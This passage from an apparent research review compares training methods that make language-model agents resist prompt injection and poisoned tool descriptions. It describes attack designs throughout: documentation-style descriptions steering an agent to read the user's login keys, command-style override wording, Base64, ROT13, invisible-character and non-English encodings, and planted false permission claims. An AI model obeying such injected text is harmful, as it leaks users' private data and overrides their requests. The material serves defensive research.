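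Most of that benefit seems to come from the scenarios with legitimate guidance. When the team generated data without the patterns that produce these scenarios, utility under the clean-behaviour objective fell to 80.8% on AgentDojo and 56.7% on AgentDyn, close to the Glaive results. So a developer who already uses DPO could probably get much of the improvement by changing only the training data.

On AgentDojo with Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, *RAISED* had an ASR of 0.5%, compared with 4.0% for SecAlign++, with no difference in utility. On Qwen3.8-27B, which had an ASR of only 5.8% before training, *RAISED* had an ASR of 0.9% and SecAlign++ had 1.9%, but SecAlign++ had slightly higher utility.

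The team also trained SecAlign++ for much less time than its original recipe specifies. Doubling that run on Nemotron lowered the AgentDojo ASR to 0.7%, but it also cut the model's score on a coding benchmark from 64.6% to 13.4%. The short run therefore seems reasonable, though it doesn't test the full original recipe.

None of these results measure resistance to poisoned tool descriptions, which needs a separate test. In the *RAISED* threat model, the tool menu is trusted and attacks can appear only in tool outputs. The attacks are also static, meaning the attacker doesn't adjust them to the defended model. The team tried a tool for adaptive attacks, but for most models and defences it never found a successful attack to learn from, and the team did not count this as evidence of robustness. Chen and colleagues also treat the system prompt, which lists the available tools, as trusted.

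The training doesn't address poisoned descriptions either. The teacher and student receive the same tool descriptions, so the loss doesn't train the student to rely on them less. A developer could change this by giving the teacher an accurate description and the student a poisoned one. That seems a natural extension, but the *RAISED* experiments don't include it.

### Training against newly written attacks

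In the methods described so far, the developer prepares the attacks before fine-tuning begins. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) instead generated new attacks throughout training. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Each task has an instruction from a trusted source, a blank space for a conflicting message from a less trusted one, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys the trusted instruction. For example, the system message may tell the model never to reveal a PIN. A separate attacker model writes a message for the blank space, tests it on the current version of the defended model, and revises it using the result. After a limited number of attempts, its final message becomes a training example. As the defended model improves, the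 attacker has to find stronger attacks.

A model could learn to refuse everything that mentions a PIN. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless training tasks that look forbidden, such as a request for a dummy PIN to use in testing, and counted refusals of them as failures. A developer who measured only robustness would have preferred the model trained without these tasks, because its average robustness was slightly higher (95.7% versus 94.1%). But that model had a lower average score on over-refusal tests (83.1% versus 95.0%) and was less helpful on a separate set of safety-sensitive conversations (61.3% versus 77.3%).

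The trained version of GPT-5-Mini did better on tasks unlike those in training. When the developer's and the user's instructions conflicted, it followed the right one 95% of the time, up from 83%. When the system message conflicted with the developer's instructions, the rate stayed at 86%.

The published training examples place the attack in a user message, but the model also improved on attacks in tool outputs. Its robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt injection benchmark, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. In terms of the transfer score $T$, training removed all the failures on the internal benchmark and a quarter of those on CyberSecEval 2.

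Guo and colleagues also report improvements on three sets of held-out attacks: fake system messages, attacks from another trained model, and saved attacks by human testers. They then had 127 paid testers attack the models and revise their attacks as they went. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the trained model, the attack success rate gradually climbed, which shows that the model still had weaknesses an attacker could learn to exploit.

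OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), which announced the work, says the improvements "generalize to new attacks and new situations". The evidence for new situations is fairly strong, but the evidence for new attacks is harder to interpret because the attacker was free to explore many strategies during training and may have written its own fake system messages. To hold out fake system messages properly, the researchers would have to label every generated attack and discard any of that type before the model trained on them. Their ablation varies the tasks but not the attacker, so it can't show how much the newly written attacks contributed.

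Tool poisoning raises a further problem for this kind of training, because the instruction hierarchy ranks whole messages. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses allowed by the source ranked $i$, from the system message down through the developer and user to tool outputs. The rule is

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \varnothing \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

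Each source can narrow the set of acceptable responses, but the model ignores an instruction that would leave none. In the original version of the hierarchy, as Guo and colleagues describe it, tool definitions belong in the system message. A poisoned description would then narrow the set before the model considered the user's request, and the model would ignore the request if the two conflicted. A model that learned this hierarchy perfectly could therefore become more vulnerable to tool poisoning.

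### Which choices have evidence behind them

The best-supported choice of training data includes legitimate instructions and harmless requests that resemble attacks. *RAISED* and Guo and colleagues both found that removing their version of these examples made the model less useful. This shows that the examples discourage blanket rules such as "ignore every instruction", but not that they help against an unseen attack family.

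There is also good evidence that resistance can transfer to new tasks, and from ordinary text or user messages to tool outputs. Training a model on its own answers helped on tool outputs too, although the comparison with GPT-5's answers covers only one model. There is evidence that training a model to match its clean behaviour preserves utility, but not yet that it transfers better than DPO, because both objectives nearly eliminated successful attacks in the tests.

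This evidence makes it plausible, but does not establish, that training against attacks in tool outputs also protects against attacks in tool descriptions, and that training on newly written attacks helps with unseen styles. The case for training on fixed refusals is the weakest, because the gains were modest even on familiar kinds of attack.

A sensible training set for tool poisoning would therefore pair each poisoned description with the model's behaviour on the unpoisoned version. It would also include unpoisoned descriptions that contain firm instructions for using the tools they describe, and attacks written by several models or people.

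## Training on one wording style and testing on others

A poisoned `read_file` description can contain an order to open the user's login keys. It can also list the location of the keys as the usual value for `path`, worded like the rest of the documentation. Either version, if it works, produces the same call. A provider has no more right to pick the user's file by stating a fact than by giving an order, so a model with source discipline should resist both. A model that has only learned to reject commands would resist the order but still open the keys when their location is presented as a fact.

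*Subverting Tool Arguments* trained a model on documentation-like attacks and then attacked it with commands. The model's resistance carried over well. The paper also took models that Chen and colleagues had trained on inserted instructions and attacked them with both commands and documentation-like text. Their resistance carried over to some commands but not to the documentation-like text.

### How the wording styles differ

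The documentation-like attack, GRAFT, writes descriptions that present the attacker's value as an ordinary part of how the tool works. The researchers compared it with nine other attacks. Three use fixed templates. Enhanced-1 puts emphasis tags around a plain command, Enhanced-2 tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and Combined also claims the task is already finished. The other six come from automated methods: AttackMove, two versions each of CTH and PISmith, and the method from *MCP-ITP* (2026), which the researchers rebuilt because its code wasn't public.

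All ten attacks use the tool description to try to make the agent call the attacker's tool with a chosen value in one argument. So the comparison changes the wording, and who wrote it, but keeps most of the other axes the same.

The researchers also measured how different the wording is. They counted "override" words, such as "ignore" and "priority", which are meant to take control of the model. GRAFT averages 0.3 of these per description, and the other attacks average between 0.6 and 4.0. GRAFT has 11.7 descriptive statements for every command, while no other attack has more than 4.0.

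Wording of this kind can change how a model treats the same value. One defence in the paper uses a language model to filter suspicious values out of a tool call before it runs. In one example, the filter removed the attacker's file path when a command had put it there, but kept the same path when GRAFT had put it there. The filter is separate from the agent but has to make a similar judgement.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, found something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. They planted a false alert on each of three versions of a compliance web page, keeping the styling and the kind of target data the same. Two of the alerts told the agent to update a record. The agent checked one against four other sources and did not change the record. It called the other a prompt injection, although it repeated the attacker's value in its warning. The third alert only stated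 that two records didn't match, and the agent copied this false finding into a report for a vice-president.

Wei and colleagues conclude that phrasing determines whether the agent's defences activate. But the third attack also required less of the agent, which only had to pass on a false statement, not change a record. With three cases and one model, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the phrasing.

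### Training on documentation-like attacks alone

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B with the two-stage DPO method described earlier. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model. Every poisoned description in the training data came from GRAFT, and none of the training pairs came from test items.

The paper calls this an adaptive defence because the defender trained on the attack it expected to face. The attacker doesn't seem to have adapted in return, since the researchers optimised the attack text using the original model rather than the trained one.

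The table shows ordinary attack success rates in percent, measured without detectors. The paper doesn't report the number of test runs, but nearly all the rates are consistent with 45 runs, in which case each run would change a rate by about two percentage points.

| Attack | Override words | Length in tokens | ASR before | ASR after | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT (used in training) | 0.3 | 70 | 84.4 | 37.8 | 55% |
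| Enhanced-1 | 1.0 | 94 | 75.6 | 33.3 | 56% |
| AttackMove | 1.0 | 85 | 68.9 | 28.9 | 58% |
| MCP-ITP | 1.0 | 106 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 60% |
| CTH-Luna | 1.1 | 805 | 85 | 22.2 | 74% |
| CTH-Terra | 0.6 | 465 | 71.1 | 17.8 | 75% |
| Enhanced-2 | 4.0 | 95 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 82% |
| Combined | 4.0 | 109 | 82.1 | 6.7 | 92% |
| PISmith-Nano | 2.3 | 337 | 55.6 | 0.0 | 100% |
| PISmith-4o | 1.4 | 307 | 44.4 | 0.0 | 100% |

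Training on GRAFT removed more than half the successes of every attack the model had not seen. The improvement was smallest against GRAFT itself, although only a run or two separates it from the next three attacks. This is odd, because we would expect training to help most against the attack family it used.

The wording may explain this. The four attacks that lost the least are all short and contain at most one override word on average. The six that lost the most either contain more override words or run to more than 300 tokens. GRAFT's descriptions contain almost no override words, so the model can hardly have learned to spot them from the training examples. More likely, the original model already recognised such text and only learned to act on that recognition. If so, another base model might show less transfer.

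The training also reduced tool-selection utility, the share of requests for which the model picks the right tool, from 93.3% to 78.0% on clean descriptions. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed (85.26% to 85.31%), so the loss seems specific to using tools. The loss also matters for the attack results, because an agent that doesn't call the tool can't pass it the attacker's value.

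We can estimate how much of the improvement this could explain. Suppose the trained model fails to use the right tool in some of its runs, and that these failures have nothing to do with whether the attack would have worked. The model then keeps 78.0/93.3, or about 84%, of its former tool use, and GRAFT's success rate would fall to

$$84.4 \times \frac{78.0}{93.3} \approx 70.6$$

The observed rate was 37.8%, so under this assumption, lost tool use explains about 14 of the 47 points (30%) by which GRAFT's success rate fell. The same calculation predicts a success rate of 63% for Enhanced-1, which fell to 33%, and 37% for PISmith-4o, which fell to zero. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than lost tool use.

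The assumption of independence could be badly wrong, because the trained model might avoid tools much more often when a description is poisoned than when it is clean. Refusals or empty calls could then account for most of the improvement, and the measurements on clean descriptions wouldn't show it. We don't have the share of attacked runs in which the agent made the call the user wanted. Chen and colleagues report a comparable figure for attacks in tool outputs. The share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack rose from 43.4% to 79.5% after training, so their model clearly wasn't avoiding attacks by doing nothing. We can't rule that out for the model trained on GRAFT.

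A model could also resist all ten attacks, whatever their wording, by never copying a value from a description, because each attack has to pass the model a particular value that way. But such a model would also ignore an honest provider's fixed setting or required code. The clean descriptions in the second stage would discourage this rule only if some of them contained values that the agent had to copy, and the paper doesn't report whether they did.

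The experiment provides good evidence that resistance can carry over from documentation-like text to overt commands, but it doesn't show that the model judges what a provider is entitled to decide. The attack used in training still succeeded in more than a third of runs, whereas training in the *RAISED* comparisons stopped nearly all the commands in tool outputs. This is only a hint that documentation-like attacks are harder to train away, because the models and the training also differ.

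### Meta-SecAlign on tool descriptions

Chen and colleagues trained the Meta-SecAlign models with SecAlign++. The inserted instruction in the training data always poses a separate task and never states a value for the task the user requested.

In the second experiment, the researchers ran the ten attacks against the 8-billion-parameter (8B) and 70-billion-parameter (70B) versions of Meta-SecAlign. They had run the same kinds of attack against the Llama models that Chen and colleagues trained to make Meta-SecAlign, so we can compare each model before and after resistance training.

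The paper reports only stealthy attack success rates for these models. An attack counts as a success only if the agent does what the attacker wanted and none of five separate detectors flags the description. All three template attacks score zero against both Meta-SecAlign models on every benchmark. These scores don't show whether Meta-SecAlign resists the commands, because the detectors flagged every template description and the scores would have been zero even if the models had obeyed them all. Without detectors, the same templates succeeded 75 to 81% of the time against Qwen3.8-27B on the MSB benchmark (MCP Security Bench).

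The template attacks also never succeed against the undefended Llama models, except that Combined has a 44.4% success rate against Llama-3.3-70B on MCP-SafetyBench. That figure is hard to reconcile with the detectors flagging all of Combined's descriptions on that benchmark, and it may be a mistake in the table.

The other attacks often escaped the detectors, so their scores are more informative. The next table shows stealthy success rates in percent, with the undefended Llama model before the arrow and Meta-SecAlign after it. It leaves out the template attacks and PISmith-4o, which the detectors almost always caught.

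| Attack | MSB, 8B | MSB, 70B | MCP-SafetyBench, 8B | MCP-SafetyBench, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 93.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 72.2 → 72.2 | 83.3 → 88.9 |
| AttackMove | 37.5 → 18.8 | 50.0 → 0.0 | 44.4 → 33.3 | 22.2 → 55.6 |
| MCP-ITP | 68.8 → 37.5 | 75.0 → 25.0 | 44.4 → 44.4 | 11.1 → 44.4 |
| CTH-Luna | 75.0 → 81.2 | 68.8 → 68.8 | 66.7 → 61.1 | 61.1 → 88.9 |
| CTH-Terra | 62.5 → 56.2 | 68.8 → 50.0 | 33.3 → 33.3 | 44.4 → 72.2 |
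| PISmith-Nano | 56.2 → 62.5 | 68.8 → 56.2 | 50.0 → 50.1 | 61.1 → 61.1 |

The MSB results look like a failure to transfer between styles. AttackMove, which adds a short command to the description, loses half its successes against the 8B model and all of them against the 70B model. GRAFT loses none against either. The detectors flagged none of the MSB descriptions that either attack used against Qwen3.8-27B, so these figures are probably close to ordinary success rates. But MSB has only 16 items, so AttackMove's fall from 50% to zero against the 70B model is a difference of eight attacks.

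On MCP-SafetyBench, however, five of the six attacks succeed more often against Meta-SecAlign-70B than against the model without resistance training. AttackMove's success rate, for example, rises from 22.2% to 55.6%. The researchers repeated AttackMove's search for each target model, so the two figures come from different attack texts, which may explain part of the increase. This doesn't explain the results for the CTH attacks, which a trained attacker model writes in one go without trying them on the target.

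Another possibility is that Meta-SecAlign-70B uses tools more readily. Chen and colleagues found that their training raised the model's benign utility on AgentDojo from 59.8% to 84.5%. In the logs, they saw that the original Llama model often produced no usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop, and that the trained model had largely stopped doing so. An agent that calls tools more reliably gives a poisoned description more chances to work. The other models they trained showed no such gain.

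Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, report a similar rise outside tool poisoning. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and its SecAlign version a tool for sending emails, but the user asked only for a summary of some messages. The messages contained no override wording. Some claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, while others said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Any reply was an error, because the user hadn't asked for one.

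Llama sent a reply in 54.0% of the cases with a false claim of permission and 49.8% of those without one, compared with 88.2% and 85.1% for the SecAlign version. The increase is almost the same in both conditions, so the training doesn't seem to have made the model more susceptible to false claims of permission in particular. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may only have suppressed responses to familiar injection patterns. That could explain why the training didn't help, but a general readiness to call tools better explains why the reply rates rose.

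However, readiness to call tools can't fully explain the results on MCP-SafetyBench. The CTH and PISmith descriptions are several times longer than GRAFT's, so the researchers also tested versions about as long as GRAFT's. Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted these shorter attacks better than Llama in all twelve comparisons (four attacks on three benchmarks). For example, the short version of CTH-Luna succeeded 69% of the time against Llama and 6% against Meta-SecAlign-70B on MSB, and 39% and 17% on MCP-SafetyBench. If Meta-SecAlign-70B were only readier to call tools, the short versions should also have succeeded more often against it than against Llama.

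The 8B model's results with the short versions are less consistent. It did better than its Llama counterpart against three of the four attacks on MSB, but worse against three of the four on MCP-SafetyBench. I wouldn't put much weight on any single cell in these tables.

### Why the documentation-like text got through

The simplest explanation is that Meta-SecAlign learned to resist commands, and GRAFT doesn't read like a command. Results on the short attacks support this. Like GRAFT, these attacks sit in the tool description and are about 70 tokens long, but Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted most of them on MSB and none of the GRAFT attacks.

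Chen and colleagues' other tests fit this explanation. When they asked the model to rewrite imperative sentences without obeying them, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the untrained Llama. The training evidently taught it to treat a command as text to work on, but that lesson may not carry over to a sentence that gives no command. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a newer training method, also lists cases where Meta-SecAlign went wrong and the newer model did not. In one, Meta-SecAlign copied a made-up claim about a share price word for word into a financial report. The list contains only selected failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

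GRAFT may also be a stronger attack. It succeeded against the Llama models 94 to 100% of the time on MSB before any resistance training. If the training slightly lowered the probability Meta-SecAlign gives to the attacker's value, the success rate could still stay at 100% and hide the improvement. A tester could check this by comparing the probability each model gives to that value, or by using weaker documentation-like attacks that succeed around 50% of the time before the training.

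Another explanation is that this defence doesn't cover the part of the input where the attack appears. Chen and colleagues put outside data in a separate, untrusted part of the model's input and trained the model to ignore instructions there, but tool descriptions are in the trusted system prompt. They say their method can't protect an agent that has to work out for itself which part of its input to follow, and a poisoned description creates that problem.

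*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) provides some evidence that an injection's position matters. Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted every injection in untrusted data that asked for immediate action. When the injected instruction was to wait for a later user message, 11.8% of the attacks succeeded, all after that message arrived. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the newest message came from the trusted user. But these attacks also involve a delay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

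Wei and colleagues found that attacks in an agent's skill files, which it treats as operating procedures, succeeded 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% for attacks in web pages. They wrote different attacks for each place, though, so the wording may have contributed to the difference. *MCP-ITP* reports the opposite pattern, with older injection methods losing most of their success when an attacker moves them from tool outputs into tool descriptions. That doesn't hold for every model, since the templates worked well against Qwen3.8-27B.

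Position can't explain the whole result, because the short commands were also in the system prompt and Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted most of them on MSB. Injections in the untrusted data can also succeed. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that adds an optimised string of text to such an injection, and it succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70B model. The description's position may well weaken the defence, but wording also seems to matter when the position is the same.

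### When the user named no value

Some of these attacks don't visibly contradict the user. According to *Subverting Tool Arguments*, the requests in MSB and MCP-SafetyBench don't name a value for the argument under attack. For example, a user might ask an agent to save a summary without saying where. If the tool description names a default folder, the agent can't tell from the request whether that folder is a sensible default or one the attacker can read.

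Meta-SecAlign's training helps little here because it only teaches the model to choose between competing tasks. *AlignSentinel* (2026), a prompt injection detector, distinguishes instructions that conflict with a higher-priority instruction from those that are consistent with one, which is more precise than treating every instruction as suspicious. But a default folder doesn't conflict with a request that mentions no folder, so a detector that looks for conflict would be unlikely to flag it.

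*Subverting Tool Arguments* uses this to explain why attacks succeed less often on MCPTox, where the user's request does name a value. Its figures for Qwen3.8-27B don't really support that explanation. Without detectors, the ten attacks succeed 76% of the time on average on MCPTox, between MSB (68%) and MCP-SafetyBench (83%). The stealthy rates are lower on MCPTox largely because the detectors catch more attacks there. AttackMove, for instance, falls from 81.3% to 36.0% once detection is taken into account.

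Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers repeated the user's request after the other text in the context to remind the agent what the user wanted. On MCPTox, this showed the model the user's chosen value again, but GRAFT's success rate only fell from 88.0% to 86.7%. An untrained model will often override a value the user has stated, even right after reading it.

A visible conflict may make more difference for a model with resistance training. On MCPTox, Meta-SecAlign had lower stealthy success rates than Llama for all six attacks in the table above, at both sizes, while results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. We would expect this if the training taught the model to follow the user when a conflict is visible. But the benefit against GRAFT was small, at 3 points for the 8B model and 6 for the 70B model. The lack of a visible conflict might therefore explain some of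 the failures on MSB, but GRAFT still works when the conflict is visible.

Cases with no visible conflict are a problem for any training method. In DPO, the developer has to supply a preferred response, but when the user hasn't named a folder, the request alone doesn't determine what that response should be. The agent could use the default from the clean description, leave the argument out if it's optional, or ask the user. If the training data always rewards one of these, the model may learn to do it even when another would be better.

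Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can solve this kind of problem. An attacker can always make up a claim that, if true, would make the action appropriate. An agent that can't check such claims must either accept some false ones or reject some true ones. In the folder example, the agent could block this attack by rejecting every default, but that would annoy users of legitimate tools. Accepting every default would keep the agent useful but leave it open to the attack.

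This argument applies to an agent that has only the text to go on. An agent that can look up who owns a folder, or ask before sending anything outside the user's account, can avoid this problem. It can also consider how serious a mistake would be, since a wrong date format does much less harm than sending private notes to a stranger. Testers should report attacks with and without a visible conflict separately, and decide beforehand what the agent should do when the user has left a value open. Otherwise, a model could fail because nobody had defined a correct answer.

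### The missing reverse experiment

The two experiments differ too much to establish that training on documentation-like attacks protects against commands but not the other way round, though their results fit that pattern. It might be true, since a model that has learned to resist the subtler attack may easily resist the more obvious one. But the first experiment trained Qwen on poisoned tool descriptions and reports ordinary success rates, while the second trained Llama models on injections in ordinary text and reports stealthy success rates.

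To find out whether training on one wording style carries over to another, someone would need to train Qwen3.8-27B on overt commands in tool descriptions and test it on GRAFT. Enhanced-2 would be a reasonable training attack because it's about as short as GRAFT and contains far more override wording. Everything else should match the first experiment, including the user requests, the attacker's values, the number of training pairs and the clean descriptions. They should score the agent without detectors and record how often it makes the correct call under attack.

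GRAFT attacks succeeded against the original model 84.4% of the time, and training on GRAFT reduced that to 37.8%. If training on commands also reduced it to around 38%, the wording of the training attacks would matter much less than it now appears. Meta-SecAlign's failure against GRAFT would then more likely come from its training on ordinary text, or from the trusted position of tool descriptions. Developers could train on easily produced template attacks and expect that to help against subtler ones.

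If GRAFT still succeeded about 84% of the time while commands almost stopped working, the transfer would run in only one direction. Developers would then need documentation-like examples in the training data, and they could learn very little from a good score against commands about the attacks that are hardest to see. A GRAFT success rate in between, such as 60%, would suggest that the model had learned something about protecting the user's values but also relied on command-like wording.

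The same setup could test the other explanations with little extra work. The tester could run each attack with two versions of the user's request, one that names the value and one that leaves it open, and could also move the attack text from the tool description to a tool output. If GRAFT succeeded equally often in both places, the system prompt would be an unlikely explanation. If it worked only when the user had left the value open, the problem would be that the attack didn't conflict with the request, and training on more examples of the same wording probably wouldn't fix it.

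## Testing encoded and non-English instructions

The attacks in the previous section differed in wording, but the model could read all of them. An attacker could instead translate the order in the `read_file` description into Finnish, or rewrite it in an encoding such as Base64. A model with source discipline should still resist it. But the attack can also fail because the model didn't understand the order, and then the failure isn't evidence that the training worked.

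### Encodings, invisible characters and other languages

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, not as individual letters. A common English word usually has its own token, while an unusual string breaks into several. Each way of disguising an instruction changes the tokens differently, so the tester should score each one separately.

A reversible encoding rewrites text by a fixed rule that anyone can undo. ROT13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and Base64 rewrites data using 64 ordinary characters. Either one turns a sentence into short fragments that mean nothing by themselves. The model has to decode the text, in its own processing or by running code, and one wrong character in a file path ruins the attack.

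Unicode includes some invisible characters and others that look just like Latin letters. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists both as ways to hide instructions in tool descriptions. A look-alike letter makes the tokeniser split a word into unusual pieces, but the model can often infer the word from the rest of the sentence, as it would with a typing error. The effect of invisible characters is less predictable, because one model's tokeniser may give each character its own token while another's breaks it into several.

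An application could remove invisible characters before the text reaches the model. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, sent eight kinds of poisoned metadata through a real MCP client and server. All eight arrived intact in the text meant for the model, and only the one in invisible characters was missing from the view where the user approves the tool. The experiment did not include a model, so it does not test whether a model would resist the instructions. Other clients may behave differently, so a tester should log the exact text that the model receives.

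An instruction in another language needs no decoding. Its tokens appear in ordinary training text, although less common languages often need more tokens per word. An attacker can also mix languages or write Chinese in Latin letters.

Some multilingual tests translate only the text around the attack. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks that plant false memories in an agent through a document. The researchers translated the documents into 20 languages but left the attack in English, and one version of the attack still worked at least 66% of the time on each of six models. Translating the surrounding text therefore gave little protection, but the test doesn't cover attacks written in other languages.

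### Reading, obeying and acting

For a disguised attack to succeed, the model must recover the meaning, treat it as an instruction, and act on it. If we assume that an attack always fails when the model can't read it, then

$$\text{ASR} = r \times q$$

where $r$ is the share of attacks the model can read and $q$ is the attack success rate among those. Resistance training is supposed to lower $q$. A low ASR could just mean that $r$ is low.

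*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a low ASR after training can be weak evidence that the training helped. The researchers trained five chat models to refuse harmful requests, then tested them with requests disguised in Base64, in ROT13, or by removing the vowels. The average ASR fell from 1.3% to 0.1%. But no ROT13 request had worked on any model before training, and Base64 had worked at most 1.5% of the time. Nearly all the improvement came from the requests without vowels, which are still fairly easy to read.

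*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models that ignore invisible text can read it. Each of five models got a trivia question with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without help, they followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. Graves then added hints about the encoding to the system prompt and gave the models a tool for running Python code. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed the instruction every time in one invisible encoding. GPT-5.2 almost never followed it in that encoding, but did so about 70% of the time in another. Graves suggests that the providers' tokenisers explain the difference, which is plausible but untested.

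All five models would have seemed resistant if tested only without hints. The hinted results show that the models could decode the text, but they don't measure resistance either, because a system prompt that mentions a hidden instruction may seem to invite the model to follow it.

### The decoding control

To find out which attacks a model can read, the tester pairs each attack with a harmless text in the same language or encoding, of similar length and difficulty. If the attack contains a file path, the harmless text should too. The tester puts the harmless text in the description field that held the attack, gives the model the same tools, and openly asks it to decode or translate the text. If the model usually gets the meaning right, including any file path, the attack counts as readable. The tester should decide which attacks are readable before looking at any attack results.

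Suppose a trained model faces 200 encoded attacks and 20 succeed, for an ASR of 10%. In the control, the model gets a matching harmless text for each attack and can decode only 40 of them. All 20 successful attacks are among the 40 that match those texts, so the ASR on readable items is 50%. With only 40 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%, but even the low end is far above the overall 10%.

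Now suppose the developer releases a successor that can read 180 of the 200. The table gives two invented versions of it.

| | Current model | Successor, equally resistant | Successor, more resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable attacks (of 200) | 40 | 180 | 180 |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 90 | 54 |
| ASR among readable attacks | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Overall ASR | 10% | 45% | 27% |

The successor is more resistant in that it follows a smaller share of the attacks it understands, but its overall ASR is nearly three times the current model's. For its overall ASR to stay at 10%, its ASR on the attacks it understands would have to fall to about 11%.

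A more capable model won't necessarily be more exposed, because its training may also improve. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models, in which robustness depended more on model family and training method than on capability. Adding a tool can also increase exposure, even if the model stays the same. Across Graves's encoded tests, the Python tool alone raised the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 followed hidden instructions from 0.8% to 49.2%. Developers who add a code tool to an application should therefore repeat the control.

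One weakness of the control is that a model may decode text when asked but not otherwise. When Graves gave the models the Python tool but no hint, they followed the hidden instruction between 0 and 11% of the time. To check for this, the tester can encode a harmless usage note, such as a required date format, and see whether the agent follows it without being told to decode it. If the agent follows the note but not the attack, it must have read encoded text unasked and still resisted the attack.

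The original model needs the same checks, because resistance training could also make a model refuse to decode anything. The fairest before-and-after comparison uses only attacks that both versions can read.

The same problem with denominators has affected a published result for an injection-trained model. Chen and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.5% for Meta-SecAlign-70B on InjecAgent. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes a rerun of that protocol in which 90 to 95% of the model's outputs were invalid and were scored as failed attacks. In one setting, one attack succeeded in 100 cases, but only five outputs were valid, so the rate was 1% or 20% depending on the denominator. One success is far too few to make the 20% reliable. When the model could make tool calls in its native format, its ASR was 5%, compared with 16% for the undefended Llama model. The training still seems to help, but less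 than the original score suggests. The invalid outputs arose when the model tried to act, so a tester of encoded attacks should report invalid calls as well as unreadable texts.

### Evidence from tool descriptions

No published study appears to have trained a model against tool poisoning without encoded or non-English attacks and then tested it on those attacks. *Subverting Tool Arguments* comes closest. It trained on poisoned descriptions and tested nine other attacks, but none is defined by its language or encoding.

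Shaikh and Montaruli did test such descriptions on their 18 off-the-shelf models. Attacks in Chinese or German succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for direct poisoning. They take this as a sign that safety training is weaker outside English. However, the Chinese and German attacks also presented the theft as a mandatory compliance step, which the direct attacks weren't required to do. One of their most effective English attacks uses a similar justification. Testing the compliance text again in English would show how much of the gap is due to language.

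The invisible-text attack never succeeded in 209 runs. As the paper acknowledges, this may well reflect a failure to decode the text. The paper reports no control to check whether the text could be decoded.

The scanner they built included a check for encoded text, but it caught none of the attacks because it looked for Base64 and similar formats and the attacker had used ROT13. A fine-tuned model could likewise learn to recognize only the encodings in its training data. If that data includes Base64, a good score on Base64 is not evidence that the model will resist instructions in other encodings, so the tester should hold out of training at least one encoding that the model can read.

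### Evidence from chat, documents and tool outputs

There is more research outside tool poisoning on whether safety and instruction priority carry over between languages. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) gave 13 models conflicting instructions from sources of different rank, varying the language of each instruction among English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. Their score is a model's performance on the higher-ranked instruction during a conflict divided by its performance without one, so 100% means the conflict did not reduce performance.

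When an English user request conflicted with an English instruction in a tool output, the models scored 54.6% on average. When the tool output was in one of the other languages, they scored between 58.3% and 64.8%. Across all settings, 12 of the 13 models did better when the two languages differed, and the average gain was 3 percentage points. GPT-5 scored above 95% regardless of language.

Moon and colleagues suggest that a change of language helps a model distinguish the two sources. This makes it less likely that language alone caused the high success rate of Shaikh and Montaruli's Chinese and German attacks, though models may respond differently to tool outputs and tool descriptions. Poor comprehension could also explain part of Moon and colleagues' result. Their baseline contains only the higher-ranked instruction, so we don't know how often the models would have followed the lower-ranked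 one on its own. Hindi instructions were among the easiest to override, and English ones among the hardest. We'd expect this if models follow Hindi less reliably, but it also fits the worry that models become easier to attack in a language as they get better at it.

These were all finished models. *AnchorRep* (2026) is closer to a transfer test. It defends chat models using a refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with refusing, extracted from English text alone. The defence was tested on 100 harmful requests in three languages. For Mistral-7B, the number that succeeded fell from 5 to 0 in English, from 12 to 2 in Spanish and from 5 to 2 in Chinese. Llama-3-8B had little room for improvement, and its number stayed at 1 in English and 3 in Spanish and rose from 5 to 6 in Chinese. The Spanish result is decent evidence that an English-based defence can work in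 another language. However, the requests tested were harmful in themselves, whereas in tool poisoning a request to open a file is harmful only because of who wants it.

The researchers had to grade all 1,200 answers by hand because automated judges were unreliable across languages. Tool poisoning is easier to grade, since the attacker's file path is the same in every language.

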